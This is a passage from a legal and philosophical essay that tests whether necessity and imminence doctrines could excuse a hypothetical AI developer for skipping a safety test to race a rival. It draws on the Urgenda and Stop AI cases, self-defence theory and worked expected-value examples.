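Dutch judges went furthest in treating a danger as immediate even when it is distant in time, though in a different kind of case. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

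The order rested partly on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Strasbourg court's case law, a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives must take suitable steps against it. The judges rejected the Dutch government's argument that climate change was too general and too far off to qualify. They held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm takes decades to arrive and falls on large parts of the population rather than on identifiable individuals. Citing the precautionary principle, they also held that the harm did not have to be certain, and that a sufficiently genuine possibility of it was enough to create a duty to act.

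The court in The Hague therefore accepted a danger that the court in Lausanne would have rejected as too distant and too general. Much of the difference comes from what each side asked for. The activists in the bank wanted to be excused for breaking the law, whereas Urgenda wanted the court to make a government protect people by lawful means. A mistaken belief in a distant danger would have done less harm in Urgenda's case. The country would have cut its emissions more than it needed to, but nobody would have gained permission to endanger anyone else.

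Under the reasoning in *Urgenda*, a government's duty to protect its people from distant and uncertain dangers would cover Lab A's untested model as well as domination by Rival B, if that is such a danger. The model threatens the same residents, and its risk begins as soon as it goes into use. A supporter of Lab A might argue that the duty requires the government to help the lab stay ahead. But the government would have to take suitable steps against both dangers, and it could hardly meet its duty to protect residents from Rival B by increasing the risk from Lab A's model when safer means were available.

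### The conviction of Wynd Kaufmyn

In 2026 a similar argument about AI reached a criminal trial. Wynd Kaufmyn is a leading organiser of Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent international ban on AI development because it believes AI will probably cause human extinction. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cut the chains.

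KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes Kaufmyn telling reporters before one court hearing that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity and had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for evidence about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. When Gazetteer SF published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Kaufmyn did not yet know whether the court would allow the defence. She guessed that the trial would last about ten days with it and less without it.

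In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail.

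It is unclear whether the jury was allowed to consider necessity. Neither the prosecutors' announcement of the verdict nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentioned a ruling on this. There are hints that the jurors did consider it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said his testimony made the verdict surprising. The Israeli news site ynet, in *The First in the World* (2026), reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That could mean the jury weighed the defence and rejected it, or it could be a journalist's loose summary of a guilty verdict.

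A ruling from a few weeks earlier offers another explanation for Russell's appearance. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the lawyer John Simpson, describes *People v Hsiung*, decided on 30 April 2026. The defendant, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, had led activists onto a chicken farm and a duck farm. The appeal judges held that necessity requires an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no legal alternative. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, and the judges took this planning as evidence that there was no emergency. The judges also found no sign that the defendant had used a legal procedure for reporting animal cruelty.

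But the same judges reversed his convictions on two charges that require a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. They held that he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly but mistakenly believed necessity made his conduct lawful. Kaufmyn faced the same trespass charge. Expert evidence about the risks of AI could have helped show that her belief was sincere, even if Judge Begert had ruled out necessity itself. It is not known whether her lawyer argued this. If the judge did exclude necessity, *Hsiung* was an obvious basis for doing so, since chaining a door also takes planning and Kaufmyn had lawful ways to campaign.

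The reasoning about planning would cause a developer particular trouble whenever a danger is far enough away to study. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code favours a developer that studies the danger and the alternatives before acting, but in California a prosecutor could use months of such study to show that Lab A had faced no emergency.

The verdict gives little guidance about Lab A, because a trial verdict does not bind other courts and jurors do not give reasons. If Kaufmyn's jurors considered necessity, they may have thought extinction too unlikely or too distant. They may equally have thought that she had legal alternatives, or that padlocking one company's door would do nothing to prevent extinction. If they did not consider necessity, their verdict has no bearing on how dangerous AI is or how soon a danger must arrive for necessity to apply.

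Kaufmyn feared a catastrophe within one to three years, and Lab A fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead in about three, so a court that rejected her plea only because the danger was too far off would have to reject Lab A's too. Lab A has the better argument that its action would work, since six more months of development could plausibly change who leads, whereas chaining a door could not plausibly stop AI development. Kaufmyn has a much stronger case on harm, because she inconvenienced a company, while Lab A would be risking at least 100 million lives. Her conviction therefore does not prove that Lab A's plea would fail, but an acquittal would have been even weaker evidence that it would succeed, because excusing a blocked doorway does not imply excusing a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe.

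## Imminence as a sign that no alternative is left

Many of the courts that rejected distant dangers also found that there were alternatives. Hungary could have tipped gravel into the Danube, the Vermont protesters had time to do something lawful, and William Batchelor had two and a half years to go to the police. Several philosophers and lawyers hold the *proxy view*, on which the nearness of a harm matters only as evidence that the person facing it had no alternative. If they are right, nobody can dismiss Lab A's argument just by pointing out that Rival B's lead is three years away.

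### The proxy view

The argument has four steps:

1. People may do wrong to avert a threat only if doing so is necessary, which roughly means that nothing less harmful would work.
2. A near threat usually leaves no time for anything else. With a distant one there is normally time to call the police, move away or negotiate, and the threat may fade by itself. Nearness is therefore good evidence of necessity.
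3. Sometimes this evidence misleads. A harm can be far off even though the only chance to prevent it is now.
4. In such a case, anyone who follows a strict imminence rule has to wait until it is too late. Necessity should decide instead.

In *Criminal Law Defenses* (1984), the American criminal law scholar Paul Robinson gave two examples in which waiting until a threat is imminent could leave it too late to act. In one, a ship's crew discovers a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship will stay afloat for another two days, but by then it will be too far out for the crew to reach shore. If they may mutiny only when sinking is imminent, they will drown. In the other, a kidnapper locks a man up and announces that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape.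 Under a literal imminence rule, the prisoner would have to wait until the kidnapper was standing over him with a knife. Robinson concluded that people may act as early as an effective defence requires.

The ship example resembles a real case. In August 1834 the crew of the *Merrimack*, a 29-year-old vessel, found a leak as they left Boston and asked the captain to go back for repairs. He refused, and prosecutors later charged crew members with trying to start a revolt. The court ruled that sailors who acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds had a defence even if it was doubtful whether the ship was unseaworthy.

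Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, argues that American judges often reach a sensible result but give the wrong reason for it. In a 1978 Nebraska case, a prisoner named Schroeder owed a gambling debt to a violent cellmate, who said he might collect some of it that night while Schroeder slept. Schroeder lay awake for hours, then stabbed the sleeping cellmate. The state's Supreme Court held that threats alone did not make an assault imminent. Allhoff thinks Schroeder should have lost because he had not asked the warden for protection that night, although the prison had apparently ignored an earlier transfer request. In a 1995 Alaska case, a man named Ha went looking for a workmate who had attacked him and threatened to kill him, and shot the workmate in the back. The judges said that "inevitable" harm is not the same as "imminent" harm. Allhoff would have rejected Ha's claim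 because Ha had never gone to the police.

Allhoff admits that these cases cannot settle the matter, because in each one the threat was not imminent and the defendant's response was not necessary. He knows of no real case in which the response was necessary but the threat was not imminent, so he invents some. In one, Bertha wants to kill Albert and is about to push him into a pit in the wilderness, where he would die of exposure two days later. In another, Denise is about to untether Carl from a space station, leaving him to drift with two days of life support. Each man has a pistol, and Allhoff thinks each is permitted to use it.

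One reply is that the danger in these stories is imminent, since the push and the untethering are about to happen and only the death comes later. The philosopher Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Self-Defense and Imminence* that it is the attack that must be imminent, so a man may defend himself against someone who is about to fire a ray gun that will kill him in ten years. This covers Albert and Carl, but not Robinson's sailors, whom nobody is attacking, or Lab A, since Rival B is not about to do anything to it that would guarantee domination three years later.

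The legal scholar Christopher, in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, adds that imminence is an unreliable sign of necessity in both directions. A man holding a gun to your head poses an imminent threat, but you do not need to shoot him if the gun is a toy or is going to jam. Force can also be necessary before a threat is imminent. Christopher describes the Western in which the good man must wait for the gunslinger to draw. Only someone much faster than his attacker can survive that rule, and attackers tend to choose slower victims. He compares imminence with the old requirement that a rape victim show she had resisted. Resistance was evidence that she had not consented, but many jurisdictions dropped the requirement because it made women run extra risks to supply proof.

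Christopher still regards imminence as useful evidence, because a killing without it is less likely to be permissible, though it may still be permissible. Others defend the requirement for different reasons. Some argue that predictions of distant attacks are often wrong, and some argue that only a person who has begun to attack has lost the right not to be attacked.

### Two women who shot their sleeping husbands

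Judy Norman's husband had beaten and burned her for years and forced her into prostitution at a truck stop. As the abuse grew worse, he threatened to kill her. The police came, but she was too afraid of him to file a complaint, and he continued to beat her, refuse her food and make her sleep on the floor. One night, while he slept, she took her grandchild to another house, came back with a pistol and shot him in the head. The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defence, and it convicted her of manslaughter.

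In *State v Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina agreed with the trial judge, reasoning that no attack was imminent because the husband was asleep, and that Norman had "ample time and opportunity to resort to other means of preventing further abuse" (quoted in Allhoff). The reference to other means suggests that the judges were using imminence partly as the proxy view says they should. But once they had found that the husband was not attacking, they did not need to look hard at whether those means would have worked. Norman had some reason to doubt that they would, because a visit from the police had not stopped the violence.

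Allhoff calls this the hardest of his cases. Norman could physically leave the house, and did so that night, so a court could still have found the killing unnecessary, though Allhoff is not sure that it should have. Christopher imagines that Norman obeys the imminence rule and puts the pistol down, and that a second later her husband wakes and shoots her with a gun from under his pillow. If the sleeping husband was an imminent threat in that story, then the real husband may have been one too, and Norman lacked only proof.

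Whether she had a way out is a question of fact. Schopp, Sturgis and Sullivan (1994), in *Battered Woman Syndrome, Expert Testimony, and the Distinction Between Justification and Excuse*, reviewed the research on "learned helplessness", the theory that abused women come to see themselves as unable to change anything, and found little support for it. They argue that courts should look at the history of the relationship and at whether legal help was really available. Lab A's claim calls for the same kind of evidence. Its necessity depends on facts such as the supply of chips and the prospects of an agreement with Rival B, not on how trapped Lab A's executives feel.

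German judges decided a very similar case. Steinhoff explains that German law limits self-defence to attacks that are under way or imminent and has a separate defence, which he calls "justifying emergency", for other threats. Someone who relies on it must show more consideration for the person they act against. The Criminal Code also has an emergency defence that excuses an act without justifying it. Both emergency defences require a "present" danger, but German courts interpret that word broadly. They count a continuing danger as present if it could turn into harm at any time, even though the harm may not come for a while, or if only prompt action can avert it.

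The woman in the German case had suffered years of worsening violence and shot her husband with his own revolver while he slept. A regional court convicted her of murder. In March 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, overturned the verdict. The judges agreed that she had not acted in self-defence, because her husband was asleep and not attacking anyone. But they held that he was a continuing danger, so she might be excused under section 35 of the Criminal Code, which covers people who commit a crime to avert a present danger to their own life, limb or freedom, or to that of someone close to them.

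She still had to show that she could not have averted the danger otherwise. The judges said that a woman can normally escape a violent husband by getting help from others, above all the state, and that a court should find otherwise only if specific facts indicate that such help would have failed. The regional court therefore had to examine what the authorities could have done for her. If she had wrongly believed she had no alternative, it also had to ask whether she could have avoided that mistake, which depended on how conscientiously she had looked for alternatives.

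In North Carolina, the fact that the husband was asleep was enough to rule out self-defence. In Germany, the outcome could still depend on whether the police or a refuge could have helped, which the proxy view treats as decisive, and a defendant could easily lose on that question. Under the German approach, the three-year gap might not defeat Lab A's plea, since a danger can count as present if only prompt action will avert it. The excuse in section 35 would not help Lab A, because it does not protect the public at large. Under either defence, a court would ask what else Lab A had tried.

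### Lazar's comparison of options

None of these judges had to say how good an alternative must be before it rules out a harmful act. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, the philosopher Lazar (2012) starts from the simple view that a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm. He shows that this view fails when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose a woman can shoot her attacker dead, with a 90 per cent chance of saving her life, or disarm him and break his rib, with a 50 per cent chance. On the simple view, she must try to disarm him because it might work, even if the chance were only 10 per cent. But if she may always choose the option most likely to succeed, she may kill him even when disarming him has an 85 per cent chance of saving her, which seems too harsh.

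Lazar proposes comparing the options in pairs. For each pair, he asks whether the extra risk that the more harmful option averts justifies the extra risk of harm it imposes. A harm is necessary only if it passes this comparison with every less harmful option. He bases the comparison on what a reasonable person would conclude from the defender's evidence, and he gives harm to a bystander more weight than the same harm to the attacker. He suggests that a defender should accept some additional danger to herself to spare a bystander.

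This matters for Lab A because an act can look justified next to doing nothing and still fail next to a milder act. Suppose Lab A could run a shortened test of two months, and suppose, with made-up numbers, that its options look like this:

| Option | Added chance of catastrophe | Cut in the chance of Rival B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month test | None | None |
| Two-month test | 0.2 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |
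| No test | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points |

If Rival B's lead would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, skipping the test looks better than running it in full, because skipping averts three points of risk and adds one. Most public arguments for racing include only this comparison. But compared with the two-month test, skipping adds 0.8 points of risk and averts only 0.5, so it fails. If a catastrophe would kill at least 100 million people, those 0.8 points amount to at least 800,000 expected deaths. Different numbers could reverse the result, but Lab A cannot claim necessity until it has compared skipping with the shorter test. Lazar's extra weight for bystanders also counts against skipping, since nearly everyone it endangers is a bystander.

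Steinhoff thinks Lazar is too kind to attackers. He imagines a victim who is almost certain to survive if she kills a culpable attacker and has a 99 per cent chance if she uses a taser. If she has to use the taser and the same man attacks her every day, she will eventually die, while he will only have been stunned many times. Steinhoff concludes that she need not accept even a small extra risk for his sake. But he thinks harm to bystanders falls under a different justification, so his objection does not help Lab A.

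### The last-chance test

Lazar's examples compare the options a defender has at a given moment. The last-chance test instead compares acting now with acting later, and a defender passes it only if acting later would be too late.

Schopp and colleagues illustrate the point with two hikers racing for ten days across a desert with a single water hole halfway. One has already tried to steal the other's water and compass. On the fifth day he holds up a box of rat poison and says he will reach the water first, take what he needs and poison the rest. The other hiker has a sprained ankle and cannot keep up. When the first hiker sets off to walk through the night, the injured man shoots him. The poisoning was hours away and death from thirst a day or two further off, but by morning nothing the injured man did would have saved him.

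The Model Penal Code comes close to this test in its section on self-defence, which Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints. Force must be "immediately necessary", so the need to respond must be immediate, even if the attack is not. The official commentary, which Allhoff quotes, gives the example of stopping an attacker who is leaving to fetch reinforcements. But the code also requires the defender to expect unlawful force "on the present occasion", and a three-year struggle over AI is hard to count as one occasion.

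Robinson's kidnapped man shows that a last chance can be a matter of degree. Suppose the kidnapper brings food on six mornings before the killing. A reading that lets the prisoner act only on the sixth is too strict, because the kidnapper might send someone else that day, or the prisoner might be too weak by then. If he waits, though, the police might find him on the third morning, and nobody would have to die. Whether he should act sooner depends on how much of his chance of escape he would lose by waiting and what he might gain.

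### The racer's best argument

The racer's best argument is that leads may compound once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. In a hypothetical example, the first new generation of models takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Rival B starts six months, or half a generation, ahead of Lab A. Three years after Lab A starts, it has completed four generations and Rival B has completed seven. Rival B is still six months ahead, but its lead has grown to three generations.

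By then Lab A would be trying to catch a competitor that had far better tools. If it had gained six months at the start, it would be level. The harm is three years away, but Lab A's chance to prevent it may end within the first few months, much as the injured hiker's chance ended on the fifth evening. This is a serious argument, and the only answer available under a strict imminence rule is that Lab A must wait.

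Allhoff accepts similar reasoning about terrorism. In his example, a training camp will disband tomorrow, and its recruits will live as sleeper agents before carrying out lethal attacks years from now. A drone can destroy the camp tonight. If nothing else will ever stop them, he thinks the strike is necessary even though the attacks are far off. But he stipulates that diplomacy and police work will fail and that the recruits will not change their minds. Lab A would need evidence for the equivalent claims.

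The compounding argument also depends on each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. If every generation took twelve months, a six-month gap would remain half a generation, and Lab A could close it in the second or third year. Even if AI does speed up AI research, shortages of chips and electricity could slow the leader, and Rival B's results could leak or Lab A could copy them.

### Last chance, or earliest and cheapest?

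If the acceleration is real, Lab A needs to gain about six months early on, but that doesn't show that it must skip the test to gain them. Six months gained by adding computing power, hiring more researchers, or running the test while work on the next model continues would compound just as well. Lab A could also save four of the six months by using the shortened test. To pass the last-chance test, it would have to show that these measures together would not save enough time.

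Some of the alternatives are expensive, and that may be the main attraction of skipping the test. Skipping it costs Lab A nothing and needs nobody's consent, because the people who bear the risk have no say. But an alternative still counts if it costs more. The International Court of Justice applied that rule to Hungary, which, unlike Lab A, was not proposing to endanger the whole world to save money.

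Rival B might also respond by skipping its own test, which would leave the gap between them the same. The injured hiker did not have this problem, since shooting the poisoner ended the race.

If compounding makes this year's test the last chance to act, the same reasoning will apply to every later test. On the invented numbers, a developer who starts level with Rival B builds seven generations in three and a half years, and from the fifth onward each takes less than four months to build. A six-month test would then take longer than building the model, so the pressure to skip it would be even stronger. Skipping all seven tests, at a 1 in 100 risk each, would create a nearly 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Lab A's argument would therefore justify never testing, even if Lab A sincerely believes it is making a single exception.

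Lab A could have a genuine last-chance claim in narrower circumstances. It would first have to shorten the test as far as it safely could, buy the chips it could get, ask its government for help and approach Rival B about a mutual pause for testing. It would also need good evidence that it was about to fall behind by a margin that could only grow, and that the months it saved would change this. Nothing in the example suggests that Lab A tried any of these measures before turning to the one that was free.

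## False alarms and the value of waiting

The last-chance test assumes that the danger is real. If Rival B was never going to take a decisive lead, Lab A had no last chance to lose, and by acting it exposed everyone to a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe for nothing. All self-defence relies on a prediction, because the defence must come before the harm. Alexander, in *The Need to Attend to Probabilities*, thinks most writers on self-defence pay too little attention to this. But some predictions are much more reliable than others, and an imminence rule mostly permits defence based on the reliable ones.

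### Why near threats are easier to check

Imagine a hundred people who each believe that an enemy will kill them within the next three years, and another hundred who each see a man running at them with a knife. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people in the first group are right and ninety-five in the second. If everyone shoots first, the first group stops ten murders and kills ninety people who were not going to kill anybody, while the second group stops ninety-five murders and kills five such people. A rule that lets only the second group shoot will fail some of the ten, although many of them could go to the police.

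The second group does better partly because its members can see the knife, and partly because little time remains for anything to change. Allhoff makes the second point about Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, noting that the United States might or might not have become a threat to Japan later. He thinks this practical worry is the best reason to keep an imminence requirement, as a "stopgap" against people who claim necessity too quickly. He would still drop the requirement where necessity is genuine.

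Lazar notes that a person under attack usually has first-hand information about the threat, while a soldier depends on reports that are often unreliable or ambiguous. Doubt about whether a threat exists makes his necessity condition harder to meet, because the harm the defender would do then counts for more, and the harm the defender hopes to avert counts for less. In an extreme case, the defender may have to surrender or rely on non-violent means, even if these are very unlikely to work. Lazar does not conclude that soldiers must meet the same standard as individuals, since he thinks that would rule out nearly every war. But Lab A's executives are like soldiers in that they know about Rival B's plans mostly at second hand.

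### When to strike first

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, denied that imminence should be an absolute condition for going to war. In *Preventive War Commentary*, Posner (2004) gave two reasons why distance in time still matters. People often give future harms less weight than present ones, though he doubted they should when the harm is national or global and mostly not financial. The more important reason was that the likelihood and scale of a distant attack are hard to judge, as the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had shown. He did not think this was a compelling argument against preventive war.

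*Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes an example from Posner. An adversary has a 0.5 chance of attacking once it has built up its forces. The attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would reduce the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A strike today would cost 5 and remove the danger. Because 5 is less than 35, Posner considered the strike justified. But the calculation omits the option of waiting to see whether the adversary means to attack.

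His son Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, both law professors, added that option. Their *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) modelled the decision to use force against "rogue" states, and their *Economic Foundations of International Law* (2013) set out a version with two countries, Home and Foreign, and two periods. Foreign is either a bad type, which will attack in the second period however Home threatens to retaliate, or a good type, which will not attack. Only Foreign knows which it is, and a good Foreign cannot prove that it is good, because a bad one could make the same assurances.

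Home can strike in the first period, which harms both countries but ends the danger, or wait until the second period, when Foreign's type becomes clear. If Foreign is good, Home has lost nothing by waiting. If Foreign is bad, Home must fight, pay for stronger defences or buy Foreign off, and this may be worse for Home than an early strike would have been.

Striking early lowers the total expected cost only if the chance that Foreign is bad exceeds the cost of conflict now divided by the cost of conflict later. In Richard Posner's example, a strike today costs 5 and the chance of attack is 0.5. If dealing with a proven enemy later would cost 8, the ratio is 5/8, or 0.625. Since 0.5 is lower than that, Home should wait, at an expected cost of 4. If dealing with the enemy later would cost 20, the ratio is 0.25 and Home should strike now.

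An early strike is therefore worthwhile only if delay increases Home's losses from the conflict. If those losses stayed at 5, Home could wait, learn Foreign's type and fight only if it had to. Posner and Sykes describe the ability to delay as a *real option*, an economist's term for the value of keeping a decision open. Part of that value comes from better information. A state should act now only when the loss from waiting exceeds the value of what it would learn, and only when acting is better than never acting.

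In 1994, according to Military Strategy Magazine, the US defence secretary William Perry urged President Bill Clinton to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities. Perry argued that the dangers of a strike would be "compounded two to three years from now", when the country would be making a dozen bombs a year. Clinton negotiated instead, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The danger grew far more slowly than Perry had feared because the delay left time for a deal.

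The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a clearer example of a case where waiting would have done little harm. Posner and Sykes note that the Bush administration's case largely fitted their model, since the administration argued that Iraq would probably cause a war eventually and that a later war would kill more people. Critics correctly doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and United Nations inspectors under Hans Blix were in the country looking for them. John Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, points out that the reasons for not letting the inspectors finish were that an invasion could not take place in summer and that troops would have to stay on standby in Kuwait. He mentions another possible motive, that the governments knew their evidence was weak and needed to invade before it collapsed. A developer with a product to sell might have a similar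 reason to avoid finding out that its rival was not ahead.

Posner and Sykes see a case for keeping the imminence rule, since leaders can use a looser standard as a pretext for war. They say the choice depends on whether a looser standard would do more harm by allowing unjustified wars than the imminence rule does by preventing justified strikes. They think early action has become more attractive, partly because weapons of mass destruction have made waiting more dangerous and partly because governments now decide on war more openly. The first reason may apply to AI, but if the technology is that dangerous, racing on a false alarm is also more dangerous. The second reason is weak for AI, because companies do not debate their training plans in public.

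### Lab A's sums

Lab A's choice differs from Home's in two ways. Skipping the test would only reduce the danger from Rival B, whereas Home's strike removes the danger from Foreign. Skipping the test also carries a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, while Home's strike makes war certain. The numbers that follow are invented. They give all harms equal weight, so a disaster caused by Rival B's lead counts the same as a catastrophe caused by Lab A's model.

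Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Rival B takes the lead, a 0.3 chance that this lead is decisive, and a 0.5 chance that Rival B then uses it disastrously. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. If skipping the test cuts that chance by 20 per cent, it removes 0.009 of risk but adds 0.010, so the overall chance of catastrophe rises by 0.001. If a catastrophe kills 100 million people, that is an expected loss of 100,000 lives.

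A small change in the estimates can reverse this result. Raising the first probability from 0.30 to 0.34 raises the benefit to 0.0102, enough to make skipping the test look worthwhile. The numbers here imply a 9 per cent chance of a decisive lead. The earlier illustration, which gave each of four assumptions a 70 per cent chance, implied 24 per cent, which would raise the benefit to 0.024. Lab A is unlikely to know Rival B's chances to within four percentage points, so it may not be able to tell whether skipping the test does more good than harm.

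That is a reason to find out more. Suppose Lab A runs the full test on its current model and spends a year learning whether Rival B has taken the lead. If Rival B has not, Lab A carries on testing. If it has, Lab A skips the test on its next model. Skipping it this late cuts the danger by only 16 per cent. Once Rival B is known to lead, the danger is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so skipping the test reduces the danger by 0.024 and adds a risk of 0.010, a net gain of 0.014. Rival B turns out to have the lead three times in ten, so waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.014 = +0.0042.

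Lab A does better by waiting because in seven cases out of ten Rival B never takes the lead, and Lab A avoids taking a risk for no benefit. Avoiding that risk is worth 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.007, which is the value of the information. Waiting also reduces effectiveness from 20 to 16 per cent, a loss of 0.045 × 0.04 = 0.0018, or about a quarter of the gain.

A stronger effect from racing can reverse this. If skipping the test now would cut the danger by 40 per cent, skipping it nets 0.018 − 0.010 = +0.008, which is better than waiting. But that assumes that skipping a test a year later would still cut the danger by only 16 per cent. If the later cut also doubled, to 32 per cent, waiting would net +0.0114 and would again be the better choice.

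| Cut in the danger if Lab A races now | Cut if it races a year later | Net value of racing now | Net value of waiting, then racing only if Rival B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | −0.001 | +0.0042 |
| 40% | 16% | +0.008 | +0.0042 |
| 40% | 32% | +0.008 | +0.0114 |

So on these numbers, Lab A has to show that waiting a year would make racing less effective by about 16 percentage points or more, not just that racing works well. The compounding argument, that early months matter far more than later ones, is meant to show this.

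In reality, Lab A would not know for certain whether Rival B leads. Suppose its information is wrong one time in five, whether or not Rival B leads. Lab A would then miss a fifth of the real leads, and more than a third of its alarms would be false. Waiting would still have a net value of about +0.002, which is better than racing now at 20 per cent effectiveness.

A strict imminence rule would require Lab A to wait much longer, until Rival B plainly had a decisive lead and was about to misuse it. There would be hardly any false alarms, but by then skipping a test might cut the danger by only, say, 6 per cent. Acting then would net 0.045 × (0.06 − 0.010), or about +0.0023. That is better than racing at once in the first row of the table but not as good as waiting a year. The best time to decide is when the loss from further delay would outweigh the value of the information gained, which can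 be well before the harm is imminent.

Lab A could also go wrong by counting only its own side's losses. Posner and Sykes distinguish Home's private calculation, which ignores the harm a strike does to Foreign, from the social calculation, which includes it. Relying on the private calculation can produce too many early strikes or too few. Suppose that everyone harmed by Rival B's lead would live in Lab A's country, but only a fifth of the people killed by Lab A's catastrophe would. If Lab A cared only about its own country, it would count the added risk as 0.002 instead of 0.010. Racing now would appear to have a net value of +0.007, although the net value for everyone is still −0.001.

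### Holding both risks to one standard

If Lab A discounts the 1-in-100 chance as speculative because no AI model has ever caused such a catastrophe, it must discount Rival B's threat by the same standard, because nobody has ever held a decisive lead in AI. If it halves both risks, the benefit of skipping the test falls to 0.0045 and the added risk to 0.005, so skipping the test still does more harm than good. If it halves only the risk it creates, the benefit exceeds the added risk by 0.004 (0.009 − 0.005), but only because Lab A treated the two risks unequally.

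In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed the warnings about AI but was sure that winning the race would be decisive. Both views are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, and both depend partly on how powerful AI becomes. A lead can be decisive only if AI becomes powerful enough for its owner to dominate everyone else, and systems that powerful could also do enormous damage by accident. Someone who doubts that AI will become so powerful has less reason to fear a catastrophe, but also less reason to fear a Chinese lead.

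The same standard can still produce different probabilities because the evidence for each risk may differ. Lab A could honestly conclude that its model is safer than it had feared. But the best evidence for that would come from the six-month test, so Lab A has weak grounds for calling the risk speculative while refusing to run the test. The standard also applies to critics of racing. Someone who thinks a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention cannot dismiss a rival's lead merely because it is uncertain.

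Quiggin goes further and argues that war is more uncertain than waiting, which favours caution. He was answering the objection to his opposition to preventive war that nobody can predict the consequences of staying at peace either. He replied that estimates of what a project will achieve always leave things out and are usually too optimistic, especially when people understand the project poorly. The results of a war are very hard to foresee, whereas waiting a few months has fairly predictable consequences, since the threat will either grow or fade. The main drawback of waiting is that one may have to fight later on worse terms.

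A commenter on his post asked why only bad things should be hard to foresee, and pointed out that Bush had considered leaving Saddam Hussein alone the more uncertain choice. Another commenter replied that the optimism in question is people's tendency to overrate the plan they already favour, and added that a country can start a war later but cannot undo one it has started.

These points apply only partly to Lab A. It wants to release its model, so it probably overestimates how much skipping the test would help. It can also release the model after the test, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe. But if leads compound, falling behind may be irreversible too. Quiggin's argument therefore supports a delay more strongly when little can be lost by waiting than when Lab A might lose the race.

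Other developers can also use Lab A's reasoning. Stanford CIS (2004), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, objected that Posner seemed to consider the decision from the viewpoint of a state he trusted, although a rule allowing early strikes would apply to every state. If Lab A may impose a 0.010 risk on everyone to reduce a danger of 0.045, Rival B may do the same whenever it estimates a similar danger from Lab A. If both labs skipped their tests, the combined risk would be about 2 in 100.

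### Huge stakes and small probabilities

A defender of racing can object to treating all harms as equal. If Rival B's domination would last for centuries, it might be far worse than a disaster that kills 100 million people, so even a small chance of it could justify a large risk. The arithmetic supports this objection. If the domination were four times as bad as the catastrophe, racing now would net 0.036 − 0.010 = 0.026, and waiting a year would net very slightly less. If it were a hundred times as bad, the harm from a false alarm would hardly matter, and racing now would net 0.89, compared with about 0.72 for waiting.

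It is reasonable to give great weight to unlikely but enormous harms, which the Vermont court's rule for the nuclear protesters did not allow. But the stakes are huge on both sides. An AI catastrophe could kill far more than 100 million people, and the worst version, human extinction, would also be permanent. Anyone who counts the lost freedom of all future generations among the harms of domination must count the loss of those generations among the harms of extinction.

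If both harms are a hundred times worse, the benefit of racing now is 0.9 and the added risk is 1.0, so racing is still a mistake. To justify racing, Lab A would have to argue that domination by Rival B would be several times worse than the catastrophe Lab A might cause. Some people may believe that permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, but most of the people Lab A endangers probably do not. Unlike extinction, a tyranny that looks permanent may also end.

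Relying on tiny probabilities has a further problem. If a large enough stake could make up for any weakness in the evidence, a developer could justify any risk by imagining a worse rival. *Invading the Moon* (2004), also on Crooked Timber, treats Richard Posner's cost-benefit calculations about disasters on the scale of the solar system as enjoyable but questions whether they settle what anyone should do. It adds that adversaries who do the same calculations may move to pre-empt each other.

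Higher stakes also make information more valuable. In the first row of the table, waiting is better than racing now by 0.0052. If both harms are a hundred times worse, the difference grows to 0.52, so someone who believes the future of humanity depends on the decision has a much stronger reason to spend a year checking whether Rival B is ahead.

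## How near and how certain a rival's lead is

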